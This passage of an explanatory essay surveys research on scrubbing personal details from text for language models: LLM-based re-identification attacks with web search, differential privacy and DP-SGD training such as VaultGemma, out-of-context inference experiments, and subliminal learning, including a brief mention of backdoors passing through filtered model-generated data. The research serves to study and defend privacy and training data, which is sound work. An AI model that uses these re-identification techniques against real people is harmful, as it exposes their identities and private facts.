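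Entity neutering, which William Mullins of UC San Diego presented at the Universidad de Chile, goes further. A model masks terms related to the company and paraphrases the text, repeating this until a separate model fails to recognise the company. In more than 500,000 financial news articles treated this way, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. Among the articles whose company they could not identify, the model's judgement of whether the news was good or bad matched its judgement of the original over 90% of the time.

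This is an unusually favourable case for the loop, because the researchers choose the model that will read the text. If they switch to a stronger one, they can neuter the articles again. Someone who publishes medical notes cannot control who reads them.

Neutering may also remove more than the company's identity. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company conference calls held after its training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. They compared its estimates of credit downgrade risk with actual downgrades over the following year. Estimates from the original transcripts were clearly better than those from neutered ones, and the neutered estimates added nothing significant to the original ones.

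Since memory could not explain the difference, neutering must have removed useful information. For example, 10,000 layoffs may be a bad sign at a failing retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company, and a reader who doesn't know the company or the number can't tell which. Wu and colleagues attributed 41% of the loss to the model relying on different passages and 59% to the model interpreting the same passages differently. They also cite a finding that models can often still identify masked companies from context.

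### From hidden attributes to hidden names

A loop that protects age, sex and location may still leave enough other details to identify someone. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) tested this on celebrity biographies, a hard case because models' training data already covers the people. The attacker identified the person every time from the original text, 78% of the time after Microsoft's masking tool and 53% after the loop. Yang and colleagues then added a second check to give the editor feedback on whether the text was still useful for a chosen purpose, here working out the person's occupation. Re-identification stayed at 53%, and the accuracy of the occupation labels rose from 92% to 96%.

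Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, made the loop look for details that could identify a particular person, in addition to the usual eight attributes. They took 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an agent with web search had found a likely identity. For each one, a model with web search first listed the identifying details. The loop then rewrote the text until the guesser could infer none of these details or attributes, and the researchers used the changes to locate risky passages. A model proposed several replacements for these passages, and the program chose the safest, using usefulness to break ties.

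Three attackers with web search then tried to identify the interviewees:

| Method | Interviewees identified, of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (masking) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| The original loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Version with a tailored list | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

This strongly supports the middle view, since the tailored version beat the original loop on both counts. But the sample is small, and zero out of 53 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Li and colleagues also had only expert-reviewed matches to check against, not confirmed identities.

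### Stronger guessers and published text

Each of these results holds only for the guessers the researchers used. In the interview study, one of the three attackers identified 40 people from the masked transcripts, and another identified only 26.

Wen and Li trained a small model to find risky passages by learning from records of successful attacks, including the attackers' search queries. Redacting those passages in their artificial interviews lowered average re-identification from 75% to 35%, a much larger drop than masking names achieved. But on the same redacted interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 11% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 50% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 Mini was small for its time, so the comparison exaggerates the pace of progress. Still, a publisher who tested only against that model would have badly underestimated the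 later risk.

Staab and colleagues reply that models that are better at guessing are also better at scrubbing, so the defence can improve along with the attack. That is true of unreleased text, but nobody can recall a published text and scrub it again. The researchers accept that their method offers no guarantee against an attacker with a more capable model or more background knowledge.

A better reply is that deleting a clue removes information that no later model can restore from that text alone. The danger is that today's guesser misses some clues. A publisher can reduce this danger by using the strongest guesser available and continuing to remove details after it first fails, though this also removes more of the text's meaning. Li and colleagues recommend testing each release against several attackers and telling participants about the remaining risk.

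### Clues spread over many documents

Checking each document separately can also leave a person exposed. Suppose the nurse mentions the ferry horn in one post, the burns unit in a second and the October street fair in a third. A guesser that reads one post at a time would fail on all three, so the loop would stop and leave the clues in place, even though anyone who read the posts together could name Harwick.

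Jeon and colleagues observed a similar effect within single texts. They had GPT-4.1-nano redact each text one piece at a time, before seeing the next piece. It removed 55% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64% when it had the whole text, because some passages become revealing only when read with later ones.

The obvious remedy is to give the guesser everything at once. Staab and colleagues tested whole profiles, but these were only about 700 words or less, and an active user may have written thousands of comments. A publisher also cannot edit text that other people already have. In the blog test by Huang and colleagues, an attacker with only basic demographic details had to list almost every author. With ten other posts by each author, the typical list had seven names.

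The problem is even harder for a training corpus. A forum can group posts by username, but nothing links a nurse's forum posts that mention a street fair to a local newspaper's report on it. The guesser could catch that combination only by reading the two together, and someone would first have to suspect that they were related.

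## The case for limiting influence instead of removing content

Supporters of differential privacy think it is hopeless to search for every clue. They would accept that a dataset or a trained model reveals things about people, as long as it would reveal almost the same things with or without any one person's record.

### Why a useful dataset can't prevent every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this goal when outsiders have auxiliary information.

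Her example concerns the height of the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose exact heights are secret, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and somebody knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The hint reveals little by itself, but together with the database it gives Gross's exact height, even if her own record isn't in the database.

The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, constructs a hint of this kind for any useful database:

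1. A useful database gives some answers that its users couldn't have predicted.
2. Someone who already knows those answers turns them into a secret key, say 0110.
3. That person writes a private fact in the same form, say 1011, and flips each digit where the key has a 1. The result, 1101, is the hint.
4. Without the database, the hint looks random. A user of the database can work out the key and flip the digits back to get 1011.

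Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this. If the answers are still accurate enough to be useful, some methods can extract the same key from slightly different versions of them.

The proof shows that a harmful hint exists but doesn't show that outsiders are likely to have it. Encrypted hints are contrived, but ordinary facts can play the same role. A list of Japanese public holidays contains no information about any phone user, yet it helped researchers work out the dates of the traces from Nagoya.

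Dalenius's goal would also rule out much valuable research. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) imagines a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding would have raised her premiums even if she had not taken part in the study. It may also help her if it persuades her to quit smoking.

A test that compares what the insurer believes about Mary before and after the study would count the finding as a privacy violation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises such tests because they treat all generalisable knowledge as a privacy violation. Dwork instead compares the study's results with and without Mary's record, and counts only the difference as a loss of her privacy.

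### A limit on what one record adds

Let K be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as publishing a noisy statistic or training a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. (Geo-indistinguishability, which researchers tried on the Nagoya traces, is a variant of this definition.)

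A count shows how noise achieves this. Suppose a hospital reports how many of its patients have a disease, and the true count is 42 with Mary's record and 41 without it. The hospital adds random noise whose probability falls by a factor of e for every 1/ε it moves away from zero. Because the two counts differ by one, any reported number is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. With an ε of 1, the average error is one patient. Noise of this size hides whether Mary was counted but makes little difference to a count in the thousands.

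The definition also limits how much anyone can learn about whether a record was in the data. By Bayes' rule, an output can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so a prior belief p can rise to at most

p′ = e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the nurse's post was in a training set, and ε is 1. Their odds of 1 to 99 can grow by a factor of at most 2.72, which would raise their estimate to about 2.7%. The maximum is 6.9% when ε is 2 and 60% when ε is 5.

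The differential privacy bound holds whatever the observer knows and however much computing power they have. A stronger model released years later can't break it, because the bound depends only on how the developer handled the data. Conformal auditing, by contrast, gives a guarantee only for one fixed attacker.

### How private training works

The usual method for training a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a version that works as follows:

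1. The program picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that example better.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
4. It averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the average, and uses the result to update the model.
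5. A calculation known as privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

With B examples in a batch and gradients gᵢ, the update is based on

g̃ = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²)]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of a gradient and the last term is normally distributed noise. Clipping stops an unusual example from having an unusually large effect, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example contributed at all.

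Random batches help too, since no information about an example can leak from a step that leaves it out. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely this way, used batches of about 518,000 sequences from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. Over 100,000 steps, the model would have trained on each sequence about four times on average.

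Large batches also dilute the noise, because the program adds it once per batch however many examples the batch contains. But they are expensive. The computation needed for training is approximately

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a larger batch only by choosing a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer steps. McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. For a budget of 10²² operations, they estimate that the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

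More computing power eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the gains level off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Improving the model further requires more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee.

### Several records about the same person

The definition covers datasets that differ in one record, but a person may appear in many. If c records change together, the maximum factor by which the odds can grow rises from e^ε to e^(cε). With an ε of 1 and ten records about the same person, that factor is about 22,000. A 1% belief that those records were in the data could then rise to about 99.6%.

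That is an upper limit, and many procedures reveal less, but a simple example reaches it. Suppose ten relatives share a house and either all catch an infection or none do. A health agency publishes the number of cases at their address, with noise added for an ε of 1. The published figure is off by one case on average, while the true number is either zero or ten. Anyone who sees a figure of 10 or more can be almost certain that the whole family was infected, even if they thought it only 1% likely before.

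Even when every record belongs to a different person, correlations between records can weaken a privacy guarantee. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) argues that no method can offer both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data was generated. In a social network, for example, Bob's arrival may lead two of his friends to befriend each other. Deleting Bob's record leaves their friendship in the data, so a guarantee about his record alone doesn't cover everything his participation revealed.

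Frank McSherry, who helped develop differential privacy, replied to a similar criticism in a comment on Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He denied that the guarantee requires records to be independent, and suggested that only other, stronger guarantees do. He is right about the definition, because each relative can still be sure that withholding their own record would have made little difference to the published figure. But a person may want to keep an infection secret, and the definition doesn't promise that.

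A developer can deal with repetition by protecting all of a person's records together. In the counting example, hiding ten records as thoroughly as one takes ten times as much noise. In model training, the developer can group everything a person wrote and clip its combined effect. The noise can then stay the same, but it is averaged over people instead of posts, so a million posts by 100,000 people provide only 100,000 units.

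McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, about 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10. The non-private scaling laws they cite would instead recommend a model of about 20 billion parameters and about 2 billion examples. Even with that much data and compute, the private model's formal protection would be weak. An ε of 10 allows confidence in a belief about one person to rise from 1% to 99.6%, the same rise that an ε of 1 allows for ten records.

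The developer must also know which records belong to each person, and this is rarely possible with web pages. Even grouping pages by author would miss a colleague's post about the nurse.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with one billion parameters. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where δ is a small allowance added to the right-hand side of the definition for rare outputs that break the limit.

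The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 800 words of English, so a long document can span several units. Some documents also appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately. Ignoring δ, the guarantee would allow a 1% belief to rise to 6.9% for one sequence but to more than 99.99% for seven copies.

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, while every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. Attackers who target particular passages and make many attempts can still extract some text from VaultGemma, though less than from comparable models.

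The model is much less capable than its non-private counterpart:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces a model's usefulness, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

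In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had these models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check their claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although the articles used for checking didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained. On AI topics, it supported 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims, 51.9% of Gemma 3's and 27.7% of GPT-2's.

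Developers can reduce these drawbacks by training privately only during fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software used for VaultGemma, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. But the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised during ordinary pretraining stays in it.

VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect data it received later, during fine-tuning. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each, then gave the models the preceding text and asked for the missing detail. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 45.8% of the details that had appeared 50 times.

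Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 needed fewer repetitions, revealing 16.4% of details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Clipping without noise delayed the leak, but Llama still revealed every detail that appeared 50 times.

With noise added and an ε of 5, none of the four models revealed anything in 9,600 attempts. That is far better than the formal guarantee for the most repeated details. For 50 copies at an ε of 5, the limit is e²⁵⁰, which rules out practically nothing. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks or larger models might give different results.

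The protection lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama and from 86.5% to 73.8% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Random guessing would score about 33%.

### What a privately trained model can still learn

Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn facts that many records support, so it can't prevent a model from learning about a subject. Private training would limit what a model learned from a single document describing a way to modify a virus, but if fifty papers described the method, the model could learn it without breaking the guarantee for any of them. A developer who wants a model without that knowledge still has to find and remove the papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology filter.

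Private training can also block knowledge that developers want. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, making 15 passes through the data and repeating each fact up to 60 times per pass. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less it learned none of them. Their dataset was tiny, so the thresholds may not apply to a large corpus, where bigger batches dilute the noise. But the result suggests private training suppresses rare facts whether they are harmful or harmless.

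Private training also does not protect people whose text a model reads after its release. Many documents mention that Melbourne has hook turns, so a privately trained model could still learn this and use it to work out where the commuter lives, even if the commuter's comment was never in its training data. Someone who wants to publish that comment safely still has to remove the mention of hook turns.

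Filtering and private training are compatible, and VaultGemma's developers used both. They filtered some personal and other sensitive information out of the corpus, then trained the model privately on the rest. Filtering reduced what the model could learn, and private training limited the effect of any single sequence that the filter missed.

### Whether accurate inference can wrong someone

In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang object to differential privacy's assumption that accurate reasoning from other people's records doesn't violate anyone's privacy. They argue that such reasoning can disclose private information. Someone whose employer correctly infers an illness may feel wronged, and may care little whether the inference came from their own medical record or from a thousand similar ones.

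The 2020 US census prompted a public dispute over this assumption. The Census Bureau planned to add noise to its published statistics using differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the noisy statistics as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

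*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) replied that the system had worked as intended. The predictions came from a relationship between names, places and ethnicity across the population, and a voter who moved to another area might get a different prediction. The paper compared this with inferring that a 40-year-old smoker has a raised risk of cancer from research done before he was born. It argued that calling such an inference a privacy violation would define science as a privacy attack.

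This is a good defence of publishing the statistics. Kenny and colleagues' result doesn't show that the census exposed any respondent's answers, and preventing such predictions would also require hiding where different groups live. But the defence only partly answers Han and Wang's objection, because a general finding can be harmless to publish and still harm someone when an insurer or employer applies it to them. A law against charging smokers more would lower Mary's premiums, but removing her record from the smoking study would not.

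## Whether models infer removed facts during training

In almost every test described so far, someone asked the model to make the inference, but nobody does that during training. Critics of scrubbing believe a strong learner combines scattered hints anyway. If they are right, deleting every explicit statement of a fact won't keep it out of the model. Otherwise, deleting those statements may be enough.

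### Why prediction can reward learning a hidden fact

Suppose a corpus calls Paris only "City 50337" and gives its distance from hundreds of other cities, rounded to the nearest 100 km. If the distances lie between 2,000 and 20,000 km, there are about 180 possible values. A model that has no information about City 50337 and treats these values as equally likely has about 7.5 bits (log₂ 180) of uncertainty about each distance. A model that has connected the label with Paris can use what it has learned about Paris, such as roughly how far it is from Sydney. Even if the distances contain random errors of up to 200 km, this model has only about 2 bits of uncertainty about each one.

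The connection therefore saves about 5 bits per distance. In general, knowing a hidden fact T saves an average of I(T;D) bits on a document D, where I is the mutual information between them. Compared with a model that never learns T, the total saving over n similar documents is

n × I(T;D)

Training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, so it can favour learning T even though no document states T and nobody asks about it. The model could instead memorise each distance separately, but that wouldn't help it predict a new one. A reader's comment on *Connecting the Dots*, the main experiment of this kind, suggests that fine-tuning simply adjusts the weights until the new label triggers a concept the model already has. The commenter doubts that this counts as reasoning, but whether it does matters little to someone trying to keep the fact out of the model.

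The same calculation suggests that inferring many removed facts would reduce a model's training loss only a little. In the nurse's post, the ferry horn, the burns unit and the October fair carry 10 bits of information about her town. A model that already knew the town would save at most 10 bits on them, and only once. For City 50337, by contrast, the saving over 2,500 distances is more than 12,000 bits.

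### The city experiment

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make this connection. They labelled Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with the word "City" and five random digits. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict each hidden city's distance and compass direction from 500 known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't copy the location of a near neighbour. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance before rounding it, and converted about half the distances to miles.

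Each question came in five phrasings. With some comparisons among the hidden places, there were 5,045 examples per place and 25,225 in total. The model trained on each example once, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times with new labels.

The data contained far more information than is needed to locate the cities by trilateration, which finds a place from its distances to known points. Paris, for example, is about 11,650 km from Santiago and 16,960 km from Sydney. Circles drawn at those distances around the two cities cross at Paris and at a spot in the Atlantic west of Scotland. A third distance is enough to tell which crossing point is Paris, because Kinshasa is about 6,000 km from Paris but 7,300 km from the other spot.

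In algebra, let x be an arrow of length one from the centre of the Earth towards the hidden city, and let aᵢ be the same kind of arrow towards known city i. If dᵢ is the distance between the two cities and R is the Earth's radius, then

aᵢ · x = cos(dᵢ / R)

Three known cities give three linear equations for the three coordinates of x. The equations have a single solution unless the cities all lie on one great circle, such as the equator. Additional distances help average out the errors. With 500 well-spread cities and independent errors, a simple program could place the hidden city to within about 10 km.

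GPT-3.5 did much worse than that program but still learned a lot. Its predictions for distant cities missing from the training data were off by 283 km on average. Predictions for cities less than 2,000 km away were worse, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such short distances.

The researchers then asked questions unlike any in the fine-tuning data, with no distances in the prompt and no room for the model to write out its reasoning. The model correctly named the city a label stood for 56% of the time. As a baseline, they measured how often it gave that name for randomly chosen labels, which would be 20% for a model that always picked one of the five cities. It also identified the right country on multiple-choice questions, even when the wrong answers were neighbouring countries. On questions about local food, it gave the right dish a probability of 57% against four dishes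 from nearby countries, which required it to infer the country from the label and then the dish from the country.

Several features of the experiment made success more likely. The instructions that accompanied every example described the model as an assistant at a GPS company with access to a database of city codes and real names, which indicated that each label stood for a real city. The researchers also chose the five cities because they were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. A model with the same bias toward famous cities would probably fail to identify a town as obscure as the nurse's.

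### Coins, functions and parities

Treutlein and colleagues used four other tasks to find out what else models could infer.

In the first, each training example reported one flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, while the others favoured heads or tails with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the training run. A single flip provides only about a hundredth of a bit about which of these two probabilities is correct. Choosing correctly 90% of the time takes about n flips, where

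√n ≈ 1.28 × [√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)] / 0.1 ≈ 11

This gives about 121, and the researchers' exact calculation gave 122. All the fine-tuned models preferred the answer 0.8, but those trained on the more biased coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly identify which coins 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. Each document contained only a tiny hint, but training combined more than a hundred of them.

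In another task, the models learned 19 arithmetic functions under meaningless names, from examples that each gave one input and one output. GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, and it did well even on unusual functions such as x + 883. But it was erratic, defining x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and showing no sign of being able to define x + 5, for which it often answered x + 2 or x + 3.

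In a harder version, the researchers picked two functions out of five, and each example showed one of them applied to three numbers, without its name. The models did better than the baseline at identifying the pair but were still usually wrong. In the last task, the models saw only whether sums of several hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. They gave the correct hidden values a probability of 80% on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

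GPT-4 inferred the hidden information better than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks on which the researchers compared them. They left out the named functions because of the cost. In the city task, GPT-4's distance error was about 180 km. In the other three, GPT-4 predicted the training examples no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage there came from what it could infer and report.

### The same hints in a prompt

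Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions. It did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parities, and somewhat better on the functions, though not as well as after fine-tuning. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on the cities, but it also did worse with the examples in its prompt than fine-tuned models did.

This matters for adversarial anonymisation, which relies on a model failing to guess the hidden fact from the text it is shown. A set of documents could pass that test, and a model trained on them could still learn the fact. However, the comparison gave fine-tuning an advantage, because the fine-tuned models had thousands of relevant examples and the researchers didn't let the prompted models reason in writing. A current model that can write out its steps could solve the trilateration equations, so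 using one as the guesser would make the test a much better check.

### When models fail to join two facts

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, reached a more negative conclusion on a task that looks easier. They taught models facts about invented people, such as ReverentDawn. One fact might give a person's birth year, and another might say that a second person was born the same year. They trained each model until it could answer over 90% of questions about the facts themselves, then asked for the second person's birth year.

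The main model, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, got 5% right, the same as random guessing among 20 possible years. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised this only to 6%. The model got 100% when both facts were in the prompt.

The models were small and are now old, but their size probably doesn't fully explain the result. Once a model has memorised both facts, working out the missing birth year doesn't make any sentence in the training data easier to predict, whereas the hidden fact in the city task helped predict thousands of examples. The invented people were also new to the model, while it had already learned a great deal about Paris. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues likewise taught models relations such as a < b and b < c during training, then tested conclusions such as a < c. Performance changed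 with the complexity of the task.

If this explanation is right, models are more likely to infer some removed facts than others during training. A principle of virology may influence the results in thousands of papers, so a model that infers it can predict all of them better. One person's home town affects only a few posts. The town may still be easy to infer when someone puts those posts into a prompt, so the greater danger to private details probably comes after training.

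A model can also combine learned facts while answering a question. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers without writing any intermediate steps must have found the year internally. By Evans's definition, this unwritten reasoning may happen during training or while the model computes its answer. So a model trained on a scrubbed corpus could still learn facts that together imply a removed one, and infer it only when a user asks a question that requires it.

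Hu and colleagues tried to help their models do this by training them to recall the relevant facts in writing before answering. This helped when the models had to recall two people's birth years and compare them, but they remained at chance level when they had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. Current models are much better at reasoning, so these results don't set a limit for them. In his reading list, Evans calls recent posts by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on earlier work. The posts are about how models reason through several steps without writing them down.

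### Recognising a description from examples

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could recognise examples of something it knew only from a description. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of this behaviour. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's answers into the conversation, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model its name.

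GPT-4o reliably recognised only one of the chatbots, Pangolin. Examples of Axolotl's vowel-heavy style even made it less likely to give that name. The models were better at describing a chatbot's behaviour than at naming the chatbot. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. It picked up the habit more readily if it had already trained on the descriptions. This suggests that earlier training can make later hints more effective, even when the two take different forms.

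Models sometimes generalise from much narrower data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century began to act as if it belonged to that century in other ways too. The unstated explanation that the text is old makes the bird names easier to predict. The model had already learned a lot about the 19th century in its earlier training, just as GPT-3.5 had about Paris.

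### Traits that pass through filtered data

In all these experiments, a person reading the training data could in principle work out the hidden fact. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. A model can pick up another model's preference from data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard procedure:

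1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They have it perform an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. They delete any output that refers to the preference.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student then names cats more often than before, although it has trained only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have passed on capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) in the same way. It adds that the usual tests can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one in which the concept of cats is merely more active.

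The original explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's preference comes from a small change Δ to those weights. For a given set of inputs, let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

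s = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any inputs, including lists of numbers, either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves the overlap at zero. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its matrix is different.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why the teacher and student need a shared starting point. The teacher's preference slightly shifts the numbers it produces, and training on those numbers produces the same preference only in a student with the same internal structure. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier studies. Other researchers traced most of the effect to a few "divergence tokens",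 the positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. When they excluded these positions from the student's training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

### Where subliminal learning stops

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. In their tests on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized set of added weights and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. They didn't find it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

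The effect also depended on the instructions given before the question. With a suitable LoRA setting, training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. That training included Qwen's standard opening instructions, and when the researchers left them out of the test, the share was only 12.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute two of the supposed limits. They found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million parameters. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. For each kind of pairing, they counted the students that chose the target animal with a higher probability than any comparison student, whose training numbers came from a teacher without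 the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

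The last column leaves out the students that failed to stand out, so the typical gain across all students in the lower rows is even smaller than shown. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. A shared start therefore isn't necessary, but it made a large difference in these tests.

The teacher's preference also changed the statistics of the number lists, a change that a filter looking for animal names would not detect. Tang and colleagues measured how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved nothing about the order of the original numbers, but in Pythia they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In OLMo, another open model, they produced only 5–36%.

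Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Developers increasingly use this method to pass abilities between models. A preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In a related test with a single Pythia model, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

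Checking AI-generated training data only for the original trait may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. But the finding is much weaker evidence about redacted human writing, because the nurse's posts don't come from a model that shares its weights with the learner, and the experiments concern simple preferences, not facts about the world.

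### Models trained on text from before a cutoff date

The experiments that show models combining hints share a more general weakness, which is that they used already trained models, fine-tuned on small datasets in which nearly every example was a hint. In the city task, each hidden place was the subject of a fifth of the examples, always under the same label. In an ordinary pretraining corpus, the hints would be rare, inconsistently worded and mixed with trillions of unrelated tokens. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this could make inference harder, though they add that more varied data might also help. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the complex inferences that would matter for safety. O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the few experiments at pretraining scale, and their small models did not recover the biology knowledge that the filter had removed.

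Historical language models offer another test. Their developers train them from scratch on text from before a certain date, which amounts to filtering out everything that happened later. The corpus still contains the causes and early signs of later events, so researchers can check how much the model has inferred about those events.

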